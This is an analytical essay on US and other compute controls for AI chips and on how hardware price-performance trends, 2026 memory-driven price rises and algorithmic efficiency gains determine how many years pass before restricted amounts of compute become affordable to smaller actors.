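# Hardware price-performance trends and the durability of compute controls under long AI timelines

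## What are compute controls, and why does the length of AI timelines matter to them?

Compute controls are rules that restrict, license or monitor access to the computing power on which AI systems run. The best known are the US licence requirements for exports of AI chips, which date from October 2022. Others include limits on renting chips from abroad, requirements to report very large training runs, and proposals to build checks into the chips themselves. The case for these rules developed when the most capable AI models needed thousands of scarce, expensive chips. Timelines matter because chips get cheaper, and transformative AI, meaning AI whose effect on society is comparable to that of the industrial revolution, may still be decades away. It is unclear whether rules designed around the chips of the 2020s would have much effect by then.

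### What compute is

"Compute" can mean either an amount of work or a speed. The amount of work is the number of arithmetic operations that computers perform to finish a task, usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are arithmetic operations on numbers with a fractional part. Speed is measured in operations per second (FLOP/s). *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale et al.) compares the amount of work to the distance a car has travelled and the chip's performance to the car's speed.

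The chips that do this work are accelerators, which are specialised for AI arithmetic. Examples include Nvidia's data-centre graphics processors (GPUs) and Google's TPUs. An accelerator has to fetch the numbers it works on from memory, so its memory bandwidth, the rate at which those numbers arrive, can limit its speed however fast its arithmetic is. Data-centre accelerators use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory chips inside the same package, while consumer graphics cards use a cheaper and slower type called GDDR. No single accelerator could train a leading model in a reasonable time, so developers connect thousands of them through an interconnect, the links that carry data between chips within a server, across a cluster or between sites.

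*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) calculates what it would take to train OpenAI's GPT-4 on Nvidia H100 accelerators. Training GPT-4 took an estimated 2 × 10²⁵ operations. An H100 performs at most 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, and the calculation assumes that it achieves 30% of that in practice. The training run would then take about 19 million chip-hours and cost roughly $100 million at $5.60 per chip-hour. Finishing it in 90 days would require nearly 9,000 H100s working together.

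Training produces a model, and inference runs it each time someone puts a question to it. A single inference takes far less compute than training. Pistillo and colleagues cite estimates for GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, of 3 × 10²³ operations for training and 3 × 10¹¹ for one inference, so a trillion inferences use as much compute as the training did. Popular services reach such totals, and Amazon's cloud business once estimated that inference made up 90% of its machine-learning workload. The difference matters for compute controls because training a leading model is one enormous job in one or a few places, whereas Sastry and colleagues estimate that running a single copy of a trained model may need only a few dozen chips. Anyone who steals or downloads the model's weights, the numbers fixed by training, can run the model without having to train it.

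### Four kinds of control

Exporters need a licence from the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to send powerful AI chips to certain places or buyers, and related rules cover the machines and software for making such chips. Before November 2026, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), the licence requirement applied to about 40 countries, and to companies anywhere in the world with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or another restricted country. A new rule then added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, on the ground that buyers there might divert chips elsewhere. Regulators mainly use total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in the number format. The H100's TPP is 990 × 16, or just under 16,000. Regulators also look at performance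 density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip.

Some compute controls cover renting chips as well as buying them. A Chinese company barred from buying accelerators could still rent them in a third country, and BIS (2026) presented its November rule as a way to close that route. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that the chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives companies from China and other arms-embargoed countries, or from Macau, access to more than 12 million TPP in total, equivalent to about 750 H100s. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the total runs across "linked data centers" that share workloads, so an operator cannot avoid the threshold simply by splitting a customer between buildings. Exporters must keep records of the data centre's checks on who owns its customers. Chips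 already installed abroad can also come under the requirement if the operator later rents them to a restricted customer. The rule took effect on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), so there is little evidence yet of how well it works.

Reporting duties require developers to tell a regulator about large training runs, but don't restrict where chips go. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 applied such a duty to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if they were trained mainly on biological sequence data. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, also relies on a training-compute threshold. Pistillo and colleagues think of such a threshold as a filter for finding models that deserve a closer look, since training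 compute is only a rough proxy for danger. The threshold is also less precise than it sounds, because most published estimates count only the final pre-training run, the main pass over the training data, while the EU counts all compute used to improve the model before release, including fine-tuning and synthetic data generation.

Hardware-enabled governance features are built into chips so that the hardware can check or enforce a rule. One example is location verification, in which a chip gives evidence of where it is. Heim, Anderljung and colleagues describe two more ambitious features in *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*. A manufacturer could sell chips that make fast connections to only a small number of other chips, so they would be useful for modest jobs but poor for training a frontier model. Or several parties could each hold part of a cryptographic key, so that a risky training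 run starts only if enough of them agree, much as permissive action links prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The networking limit was only a proposal when they wrote, and they considered shared keys more speculative still.

### Why compute looks governable

The argument for targeting compute starts by comparing it with the data, algorithms and skilled people that AI developers also need. An algorithm is very hard to contain once published; the US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed. Skilled people are hard to count, and their civil liberties limit how far a government can control them. Chips are physical objects, and Sastry and colleagues identify four properties that follow from this or accompany it.

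Large quantities of compute are detectable. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling and networking, and needs a building with permits and a grid connection. Compute is excludable because a chip's holder can stop others from using it, and two users cannot have the same chip's output at the same time. It is quantifiable because inspectors can count chips and look up what each can do. Few firms make it. In 2024 the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC produced the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds, and Nvidia had over 90% of the market in data-centre GPU design.

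Some of these properties are more reliable than others. Excludability should last because it comes from the nature of hardware. Detectability depends on scale, and even a large data center is hard to interpret from a satellite picture, which shows the building but not whether it holds ordinary servers or what model is inside. The concentration of suppliers reflects the current state of the chip industry and could change.

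Sastry and colleagues put the dependence on circumstances more exactly, in what remains the original statement of the problem. Governing AI through compute works better, other things being equal, under three conditions:

1. reaching a given level of capability takes a large amount of compute;
2. each unit of compute is expensive;
3. using a large amount of compute requires a large data centre.

All three were weakening when they wrote. Better algorithms reduce the number of operations needed for a given capability. Hardware gets cheaper, with price-performance (computing speed per dollar, after inflation) doubling every two to two and a half years on the measurements they cite. Training methods that need less communication between chips could let a developer spread one run over several smaller sites. The effects of better algorithms and cheaper hardware also multiply, because the cost of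 a given capability is the number of operations times the price per operation. If both halve, the cost falls to a quarter.

Sastry and colleagues reply that the richest developers can use the same improvements to train larger models, so the most capable systems should stay with a few large, visible firms as long as more compute keeps producing more capable models. On this view, controls gradually stop limiting who can reach any fixed level of capability but still limit who can reach the frontier. That is reassuring if the danger comes from having the most capable systems, but much less so if models become dangerous at some absolute level of capability, for example when they can help a user make a pathogen. The cost of reaching that level keeps falling however far the frontier advances.

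### When a control binds

A control *binds* for an actor if it stops that actor from getting a given amount of compute, or makes that compute much more expensive or much slower to get. Whether a control binds depends on the actor and the amount, so the same rule may bind for a start-up but leave a large state unaffected. A reporting requirement alone hardly binds in this sense, though it may help a regulator see where a binding rule is needed.

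Three tests help to decide whether a control restricts an actor and will continue to do so. The first is cost relative to the actor's budget. A price of $100 million excludes nearly every individual and criminal group, but no major government. The second is whether the actor could assemble the compute without a regulator, a cloud company or a foreign intelligence service noticing. The third is whether the actor depends on a few suppliers, since a rule on chip sales works only while the buyer has no other source.

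The three conditions above concern budget and visibility, not suppliers. Over decades, suppliers may matter most when the actor is a state. A state can pay high prices and try to hide a building, but replacing a supplier like ASML could be harder, since its machines took several decades and billions of dollars to develop. Export controls also give the target a reason to make that investment, and Sastry and colleagues worry that China could end up with a completely separate supply chain.

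A control that holds for five years may fail over thirty. If only hardware improves, and the price of an operation halves every two and a half years, a training run that costs $100 million today will cost $25 million in five years, which is still out of reach for most. In thirty years it will cost about $25,000, the price of a car. Prices may well not fall that fast for that long.

Thirty years would also give governments time to do better. They could negotiate agreements, train inspectors, and require new features in chips early enough for older chips to wear out and leave the installed base, the stock of all accelerators in use. These steps require governments to act, whereas prices fall without their consent. The record so far is not encouraging. Executive Order 14110 lasted less than fifteen months. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide scheme for chip exports that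 BIS published in January 2025, was never enforced, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), and BIS formally rescinded it in November 2026.

How much this matters depends on when transformative AI arrives, and forecasts made in 2026 differ widely. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, by Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, moved Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of coding at an AI company from late 2029 to mid-2028. By 10 November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expected an AI researcher better than the best human teams during 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. Their main evidence was an estimate by the research organisation METR that the AI company Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as it used to, mostly thanks to AI.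 Anthropic redacted the most important data behind that estimate, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that figures from inside OpenAI and Google show AI managing much shorter tasks in real work than such forecasts imply. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a survey from April and May, gives much later dates. It defined artificial general intelligence as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will judge such AI to exist before 2100. If so, the median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065; superforecasters, people with strong forecasting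 records, gave 2047. Multiplying the medians gives a crude estimate of about a 20% chance by 2039. The panel's dates may well be too late, since its median expert expected the best AI at the end of 2026 to complete software tasks of 3.4 hours with 80% reliability, and METR measured a model at just over three hours before the survey had closed. Even after a heavy discount for that, there is still a substantial chance that controls written in the 2020s will have to work in the 2040s.

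## How fast is computation getting cheaper?

Whether an actor who cannot afford a restricted amount of compute today could afford it in the 2040s depends heavily on price-performance. For a single chip, this is its speed divided by its price. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that buyers paid about $26,000 for an H100 in 2025. The chip's peak speed is 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so each dollar bought about 38 billion operations a second.

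The H100 offered about 610 billion bit-operations per second per dollar, measured by TPP, which accounts for the bit length of the numbers processed. In late 2025, Nvidia's GB300, from the Blackwell generation that succeeded the H100, offered about 2.3 times as much per dollar.

Price-performance in this sense leaves out electricity, cooling and the server around the chip, and it uses a peak speed that real workloads rarely reach. Adjusting it for inflation takes some judgement because no price index covers AI hardware and services as a whole. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* uses US consumer prices, which show what else the money could have bought. The measure also excludes better algorithms, which have cut the cost of AI faster than chips have. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the price of reaching a fixed benchmark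 score fell five- to tenfold a year between April 2024 and November 2025, and that algorithms alone account for about a threefold fall. Chip controls act on hardware, though, so the hardware trend has to be measured separately.

### Three measurements

In 2022 Epoch AI merged two older datasets into a list of 470 GPUs that Nvidia, AMD and Intel released between 2006 and 2021. Their 32-bit computing speed per dollar doubled every 2.46 years, with a 95% interval of 2.24 to 2.72 years. For GPUs that machine-learning researchers used, it doubled every 2.07 years, but that estimate rests on only 26 GPUs, with an interval of 1.54 to 3.13 years. Epoch thought at the time that a doubling time below two years was implausible on this evidence.

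*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) covers 102 data-centre GPUs, the type of chip that dominates AI work, that Nvidia released from 2007 to 2025. Its peak speeds come mostly from Nvidia's own documents and its launch prices from online databases. In the paper's exponential fits, speed on 16-bit numbers grew by 62% a year. Launch prices rose by about 15% a year, so speed per dollar grew by 41% a year (1.62 ÷ 1.15 ≈ 1.41), doubling every two years. On 32-bit numbers, speed per dollar grew by 31% a year, doubling roughly every two and a half years. Speed per dollar grew slightly more slowly for each year's fastest chip than for the range as a whole, because prices rose most for the fastest chips.

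The newest estimate, which Epoch AI published in 2026, counts purchases instead of models. For each quarter from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, it divides the combined TPP of the accelerators that vendors sold by the money that buyers spent on them:

price-performance = Σ (TPP × units sold) ÷ Σ (price × units sold)

The calculation covers 24 accelerators from Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon, Huawei and Cambricon. In each quarter's average, chips are weighted by their share of that quarter's spending. The average grew by an estimated 49% a year (90% interval 36% to 66%), doubling every 1.7 years.

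That growth was very uneven. Price-performance rose only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, when most spending went to H100s and their close relatives, and then roughly 100% a year as Blackwell chips took over. The H100's own price-performance rose only 25% over the whole period, through modest price cuts and general inflation. Most of the improvement therefore came from a single change of generation, and twelve quarters with one such change are weak evidence for a long-run rate. The interval reflects the scatter of those quarters around the curve, not uncertainty about whether the next generation will bring a similar gain. The summary rate also depends on the method, since comparing only the first and last quarters gives about 40% a year.

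| Study | Chips | Format and weighting | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2022 | 470 GPUs, 2006–2021 | 32-bit, each model counts equally | 33% | 2.5 years |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | Nvidia data-centre GPUs, 2007–2025 | 32-bit, each model counts equally | 31% | 2.5 years |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | Nvidia data-centre GPUs, 2007–2025 | 16-bit, each model counts equally | 41% | 2.0 years |
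| Epoch AI, 2026 | 24 accelerators, 2023–2025 | TPP, weighted by spending | 49% | 1.7 years |

These differences compound into large ones. Over twenty years, a dollar comes to buy about 230 times as much computation at 31% annual growth, about 940 times as much at 41%, and about 2,900 times as much at 49%.

### Why the estimates disagree

Number format probably matters most. Shorter numbers are less precise, but a chip can process more of them each second, and AI models tolerate the lost precision better than most scientific software does. Bergal's 2019 study, which Epoch AI reviewed in 2022, found that GPU price-performance doubled every 4.4 years on 32-bit numbers, every 3.0 years on 16-bit numbers, and every 1.8 years on 16-bit numbers with an instruction that multiplies and adds in one step. Epoch distrusted the last figure because it seemed to depend on nine data points. It found no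 significant difference between 16 and 32 bits in its own data, but those data ended in 2021 and included few of the specialised chips that have since become dominant.

The 16-bit growth rate of 41% also includes the whole gain from switching from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers. Nvidia's chips had no 16-bit hardware before 2016, so Del Sozzo and colleagues used 32-bit speeds for the earlier years, which fairly reflects what a buyer could do with the chips.

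TPP should remove this problem, because halving the bit width usually doubles the speed and leaves their product unchanged, but the newest chips break that pattern. Nvidia's B300, the GPU inside GB300 systems, performs 4,500 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers and 14,000 trillion on 4-bit numbers, so its TPP is 36,000 at 8 bits and 56,000 at 4 bits. US export rules use the higher value. Epoch AI seems to do the same, since it puts the GB300 at roughly 200 times the performance of the P100, a 2016 chip with a TPP of about 300. If the GB300 were counted at its 8-bit speed, the average for the end of 2025 would be about a fifth lower, and growth between the first and last quarters would drop from about 40% a year to about 30%. The 4-bit speed helps anyone whose model runs well on such short numbers, but it isn't a general improvement in the hardware.

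Mixing formats is also the main objection to "Huang's law", named after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. A 2024 version of it claims a thousandfold gain in eight years, from 19 trillion operations a second on the P100 to 20,000 trillion on the Blackwell B200. The P100 figure is for 16-bit numbers and the B200 figure for 4-bit numbers, which accounts for a factor of four. Another factor of two comes from sparsity, a feature that skips zeros when the data contain enough of them. That leaves a speed gain of about 130 times, which is still very large but ignores the newer chip's much higher price. Del Sozzo and colleagues add that the comparison rests on five chips, and that its implied growth of 138% a year is no guide to future growth because bit widths cannot keep shrinking.

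The choice of chips also matters. An earlier Epoch dataset of about 170 devices gave growth of 30% a year in both formats. Del Sozzo and colleagues object that such a list gives rarely used devices as much weight as the standard ones. They also object to Epoch's separate trends for ordinary arithmetic units and specialised AI units, since designers trade one for the other within the limited space on a chip. Weighting by spending, as Epoch AI did in 2026, deals with the first objection, but the average can then rise simply because customers move to a better chip that was already on sale.

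Prices are the weakest part of this evidence. Nvidia usually announces no list price for its best chips, and large customers negotiate bulk deals. Del Sozzo and colleagues dropped about a third of their GPUs from the per-dollar analysis because they had no prices for them. They also use nominal dollars. US inflation averaged roughly 2.5% a year over the period, so their 41% would be nearer 44% in real terms. Epoch AI estimates what buyers paid from reported transactions, order values and executives' remarks, but it uses one price for a chip's whole sales run, except for the H100 line.

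Measured price-performance also depends on the seller's margin. Epoch AI values Nvidia's chips at their selling price. Google and Amazon make accelerators mainly for their own data centres, so Epoch AI values those at what the companies pay their manufacturing partners. Google's TPU v6e therefore appears to offer 5.9 times the H100's performance per dollar, but nobody outside Google could buy it on those terms. Nvidia's gross margin is about 75%, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly warns biggest customers of 15% price hikes on AI servers* (2026), so changes in its pricing power can greatly change price-performance for outside buyers while the technology stays the same.

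The longer series deserve more weight for a question about decades because they span many generations of chips. They point to a doubling every two to two and a half years. The 1.7-year figure is better evidence of what large buyers recently experienced, and part of that faster rate seems to come from a shorter number format.

### Where the gains came from

Several kinds of improvement produced these rates, and only some of them can continue for long. Del Sozzo and colleagues identify the main kinds but do not estimate how much each contributed, because that would require design details that chip companies do not disclose.

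Smaller transistors let manufacturers fit more arithmetic units into the same area of silicon. Manufacturers have shrunk transistors over many generations, which is the improvement behind Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles about every two years. Further shrinking is getting harder, as the slowdown in ordinary processors shows, and physics limits how far it can go.

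Larger chips raise the speed of one accelerator much more than the speed that a dollar buys. Nvidia's dies (single pieces of silicon) are already close to the largest area that a lithography machine can print in one exposure, so with Blackwell in 2024 Nvidia joined two dies in one package. Designers can do this again with three or four dies. A second die roughly doubles the amount of silicon as well as the speed, though smaller dies save some money because they have fewer defects than one enormous die would. Growth in silicon per accelerator probably also helps explain why launch prices have risen so fast.

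Specialised units brought a much bigger gain per dollar. In 2017 Nvidia introduced Tensor Cores, circuits that multiply small blocks of numbers. The first version multiplied two 4×4 blocks and added a third, performing 64 multiply-and-add steps per clock cycle, and later versions handle larger blocks. Nvidia also took chip space away from 64-bit arithmetic, which scientists need and AI does not, but a designer can reassign that space only once. The chip family behind the A100, released in 2020, had 32 ordinary 64-bit units in each of its processing blocks, and the B300 has fewer than eight.

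Number formats can only be shortened so far. Going from 32 bits to 4 takes three halvings, and two more reach a single bit, the minimum. Accuracy drops well before then, and the methods that convert a model to short numbers add work.

Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate that 16-bit hardware and Tensor Cores together raised 16-bit speed by roughly a factor of ten, or about 14% a year over the eighteen years of their data. Without that gain, their 41% annual growth rate would fall to about 24%, a doubling every 3.2 years. This crude calculation may remove too much, since some of the tenfold gain must have come from having more transistors to build the units with. Still, at 24% a year a dollar would buy only about 70 times as much computation after two decades, compared with 940 times at 41%. Del Sozzo and colleagues doubt that the past rates will continue, because so many of the gains came from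 what they consider short-term solutions.

A reasonable reply is that most gains in the history of computing could happen only once. The research group AI Impacts estimated in 2019 that the price-performance of general-purpose processors had improved tenfold every 7.7 years since 1940, a figure Epoch AI cites. That trend began before the transistor existed and continued through several replacements of the underlying technology. Someone who had listed the available improvements in 1960 would have missed most of the ones that followed. This record makes a complete halt unlikely, but I think it is too weak a basis for expecting the fast 2016–2025 rates to persist for another twenty years.

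### What happened to prices in 2026

A shortage of memory chips worked against this trend in 2026. AI accelerators need large amounts of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which takes about four times the wafer area of the same quantity of conventional memory. Manufacturers moved capacity to HBM, and conventional memory ran short. Tom's Hardware reported in August that contract prices for conventional memory rose 90% to 95% in the first quarter, and that analysts had projected a further rise of about 60% in the second.

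Memory is now a large part of the price of an AI system. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's memory costs soar 485%, latest AI systems now cost $7.8 million* reports Morgan Stanley's estimate for a rack of 72 GPUs from Rubin, Nvidia's generation after Blackwell. The rack would cost large cloud companies about $7.8 million, compared with about $4 million for a GB300 rack. The GPUs, at $55,000 each, account for about half of the Rubin rack's price, and memory accounts for about $2 million. Exame's *Novo sistema de IA da Nvidia terá custo recorde por rack* (2026) reports a higher estimate of $9.1 million from the research firm Bernstein, more than a third of it for memory and storage.

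By Morgan Stanley's figures, a Rubin rack must do almost twice the work of a GB300 rack to keep price-performance level, and nearly three times the work to match a year of 49% growth in price-performance. Comparing racks may be too pessimistic, because a Rubin rack is a bigger machine. Bernstein expects a one-gigawatt data centre to cost $47 billion with Rubin, 16% more than the $40.5 billion it expects with the previous generation. If Rubin does at least 16% more work per watt, a whole data centre will offer at least as much computing per dollar as one built with the previous generation, and Nvidia's past generations have usually improved by more than that.

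Existing designs are also getting more expensive. Nvidia has told some large customers that many servers shipping from early 2027, including Blackwell systems, will cost over 15% more, according to a Bloomberg report that Tom's Hardware summarises. A 15% rise on an unchanged chip cancels four or five months of price-performance progress at the rates above.

Rental prices rose much more. *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), by SemiAnalysis, a research firm that surveys over 100 buyers and sellers and also helps arrange rentals, reports that the price of an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. A dollar therefore bought 28% less time on the same chip. One cause was demand from AI companies. Another was more expensive memory, which led server makers to raise their prices by more than their own costs had risen. Some cloud operators then postponed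 or abandoned new installations, and the reduced capacity pushed rents up further.

Rental prices were still rising in the autumn. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*, using figures from the data company Ornn, reported in October that rents since January had risen 160% for the H200, 120% for the B200 and 35% for the H100. *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026) puts these increases at 143%, 111% and 54%, using the same data. Asianet Newsable gives a range of 9% to 143% for the gap between current rents and a standard depreciation schedule, so one of the two reports may have confused the measures. Ornn's prices fell in the first quarter, while SemiAnalysis's contract prices were climbing, which suggests that the two firms track different parts of the market.

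Posted prices for newer chips have also risen. The cloud company Nebius raised its hourly rate for an H100 from $3.85 to $4.50 on 1 October, and for a B300 from $7.85 to $9.50, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*. At those rates a B300 costs 2.1 times as much as an H100 and has about 3.5 times its TPP at 4 bits, but only about 2.3 times at 8 bits. A customer who computes at 8 bits therefore gets less than 10% more arithmetic per dollar from a B300 than from an H100, which launched in 2022. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, which tracks posted prices at 75 providers, finds one exception to the general rise. The median price for the oldest group of cards fell from $1.77 an hour in October 2024 to $1.06 in November 2026, although the mix of cards on offer changed from month to month.

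For renters, the trend reversed in 2026, and an hour on the same chip cost more at the end of the year than at the start. The trend for buyers is less certain because Epoch AI's series ends in the last quarter of 2025, before most of the price rises. Their price-performance probably grew more slowly in 2026 than in 2025 and may have stalled. However, peak arithmetic may understate what buyers gained. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6 times in a year while its 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6 times, so each unit of arithmetic yielded considerably more useful work.

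A pause would not be unusual, since price-performance was also nearly flat during the shortage of 2023 and early 2024 and then caught up within about eighteen months. According to Exame, Huang has warned that the memory shortage may last "a few years". If prices return to the old trend afterwards, the shortage will have delayed cheap compute by about that long.

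## How soon does a restricted amount of compute become affordable?

Suppose that a fixed amount of compute costs C dollars today and that price-performance grows by a steady fraction g each year. After t years the same compute costs C ÷ (1+g)^t. It comes within a budget of B dollars when

t = ln(C/B) ÷ ln(1+g)

where ln is the natural logarithm. The top of the fraction depends on how many times too expensive the compute is today, and the bottom on how fast the price falls. A fall from $10 million to $1 million takes as long as a fall from $1 million to $100,000, because each is a factor of ten.

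An error in today's price has a limited effect on the wait. If C is really twice as high, the wait lengthens by one doubling time, which is 1.7 years at 49% growth, 2.6 years at 30% and 5 years at 15%. An error in g scales the whole wait. The examples below use these three growth rates because Epoch AI measured 49% for 2023 to 2025, the longer series are nearer 30%, and 15% represents a marked slowdown.

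### 12 million TPP

The November 2026 US rule on remote access sets its licence threshold at 12 million TPP. That much computing power can train or run advanced AI models, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).

Epoch AI estimates that the average dollar spent on accelerators at the end of 2025 bought about 1.4 TPP. Chips with 12 million TPP in total therefore cost about $8.6 million. If TPP per dollar grows 30% a year, they would cost $1 million after ln(8.6) ÷ ln(1.3) ≈ 8.2 years, in early 2034, and $100,000 after 17 years, around the end of 2042.

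The starting price depends heavily on the chip. Twelve million TPP cost about $19.5 million in H100s in 2025. The same amount cost about $3.3 million in Google's TPU v6e, though only at the price Google paid its manufacturing partners. That gap equals nearly seven years of progress at 30% annual growth in price-performance.

A control that makes compute k times as expensive without blocking supply also delays buyers, by ln(k) ÷ ln(1+g) years. In 2025 the H20, a slower chip that Nvidia designed for sale to China under earlier US limits, offered about a third of the H100's TPP per dollar in Epoch AI's data. A buyer who could get only H20s therefore paid about three times as much for peak arithmetic. That is a delay of 2.8 years if price-performance grows 49% a year, 4.2 years at 30% and 7.9 years at 15%, so the same markup is a much stronger control when chips improve slowly.

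The $8.6 million covers only the chips. GPUs account for about half of Morgan Stanley's price for a Rubin rack, so adding servers and networking might double the cost and lengthen each wait by one doubling time. Electricity is harder to include because better chips do not make a kilowatt-hour cheaper. A cluster of 750 H100s has about 12 million TPP and would draw nearly a megawatt, based on Sastry and colleagues' figure for a larger cluster. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, running it for 90 days would cost about $200,000, so someone with $100,000 could not pay for the electricity even if the chips were free. Newer chips do more work per watt, but any cost that falls more slowly than g will eventually make up most of the total.

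Better chips do not make licences cheaper either. A large Chinese company could already afford $8.6 million many times over, so the waits calculated here matter more for small companies, criminal groups and individuals, for whom price is the main barrier.

### A training run of 10²⁶ operations

Executive Order 14110 set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations. An H100 performs about 3 × 10¹⁴ operations a second at the 30% of peak speed that Sastry and colleagues assumed, so a run of that size takes about 94 million chip-hours. It costs about $220 million at SemiAnalysis's March 2026 contract price of $2.35 per chip-hour. Rental prices normally cover the server and its electricity as well as the chip.

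About 10,700 H100s would have to run for the whole year. A developer who wanted to finish in 90 days would need about 43,000, which would cost $1.1 billion to buy at Epoch AI's figure of $26,000 each.

| Compute | Cost today | Budget | Wait at 49% | Wait at 30% | Wait at 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 million TPP, chips only | $8.6 million | $1 million | 5.4 years | 8.2 years | 15.4 years |
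| 12 million TPP, chips only | $8.6 million | $100,000 | 11.2 years | 17.0 years | 31.8 years |
| 10²⁶ operations, rented | $220 million | $10 million | 7.8 years | 11.8 years | 22.1 years |
| 10²⁶ operations, rented | $220 million | $1 million | 13.5 years | 20.6 years | 38.6 years |
| 10²⁶ operations, rented | $220 million | $100,000 | 19.3 years | 29.3 years | 55.1 years |

The cost of the run is uncertain. At the $5.60 per chip-hour that Sastry and colleagues used for GPT-4, the run would cost about $520 million, which adds 3.3 years to each wait at 30% growth. At the original chip-hour price, running the chips at 40% of their peak speed instead of 30% would lower the cost to about $165 million and shorten each wait by 1.1 years. Both changes are small compared with the 25-year difference between the waits at the fastest and slowest growth rates for a $1 million budget. Nobody knows which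 of those rates will hold until the 2040s, so the formula gives a range of dates spanning decades.

### Cheaper compute helps rich developers too

The person who can newly afford 10²⁶ operations in 2046 will not be the only one to have gained from cheaper chips. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, set out a simple model of who gains what, which they adapted from a 2020 paper by Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe about training data. In the model, hardware turns an investment of i dollars into b = f_h(i) operations, and the training algorithm turns those operations into a model with performance p = f_a(b). Together these give

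p = f_a(f_h(i))

Performance here means a direct measurement, such as a model's error rate on test data. Pilz and colleagues distinguish it from capability, which is what the model can do in the real world and may appear abruptly as performance rises. Better chips raise f_h and better algorithms raise f_a, so a given investment buys more performance each year.

That has two consequences. The *access effect* is that a given level of performance costs less, so more people can reach it. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The *performance effect* is that a given budget buys better performance, so those who could already afford the old level go beyond it.

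Pilz and colleagues illustrate the two effects with a large developer, a company with a moderate budget and an individual. At first, none of them can train a model with some new capability. As efficiency improves, the large developer reaches it first, then the company and eventually the individual, by which time the large developer is far ahead.

If budgets stay constant, the formula also gives the time between when two developers can afford the restricted amount of compute, which depends on the ratio of their budgets. A developer with $1 million trails one with $220 million by 20.6 years if chip price-performance improves by 30% a year and nothing else changes.

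Better algorithms shorten all these waits. If the number of operations needed falls by a factor of a each year, the formula's denominator becomes ln(1+g) + ln(a). Several estimates for language models put a at about three or four. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists an Epoch AI estimate that the requirement halves every eight months (a factor of 2.8 a year), an estimate of three by Gundlach and colleagues, and a guess of about four by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. With a = 3 and 30% hardware growth, the capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today comes within a $1 million budget after 4.0 years instead of 20.6, and within $100,000 after 5.7 years instead of 29. For the work that 12 million TPP can do today, the waits drop from 8.2 and 17 years to 1.6 and 3.3. The hardware rate then matters much less, since the four-year wait becomes 3.6 years at 49% and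 4.4 at 15%. The true value of a could be much higher. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimates that the requirement falls several-fold a year, possibly tenfold or more. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, fits a trend for each score on a benchmark index, using the models that had reached that score with the least training compute so far. The 60 in its title is an average with subjective weights, and the median trend is about 16. A commenter on the piece considered 60 too high and three too low, partly because the lower estimates leave out gains from later training and from distillation, in which a small model learns from a stronger one's outputs. At a = 10, the four-year wait falls to about two.

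Pilz and colleagues note several ways the real gap differs from the one in their simple model. Leading developers' spending on training compute has doubled about every two years. At that pace, with a = 3 and 30% hardware growth, each year adds about three months to the lag of someone with a fixed budget. Leaders can also keep discoveries to themselves. OpenAI published details of GPT-2's design, data and algorithms in 2019 but almost none for GPT-4 in 2023.

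Even published algorithms may help small developers less than large ones. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* discusses the claim that a few methods whose benefit depends on the size of the run account for most of the apparent progress in pre-training. Its hypothetical example is a method that cuts the compute needed by a factor of two at 10¹⁵ operations and by a factor of a thousand at 10²⁵. If much of the progress is like that, savings measured on large runs overstate the gains for small developers, and the four-year estimate of the wait is too short.

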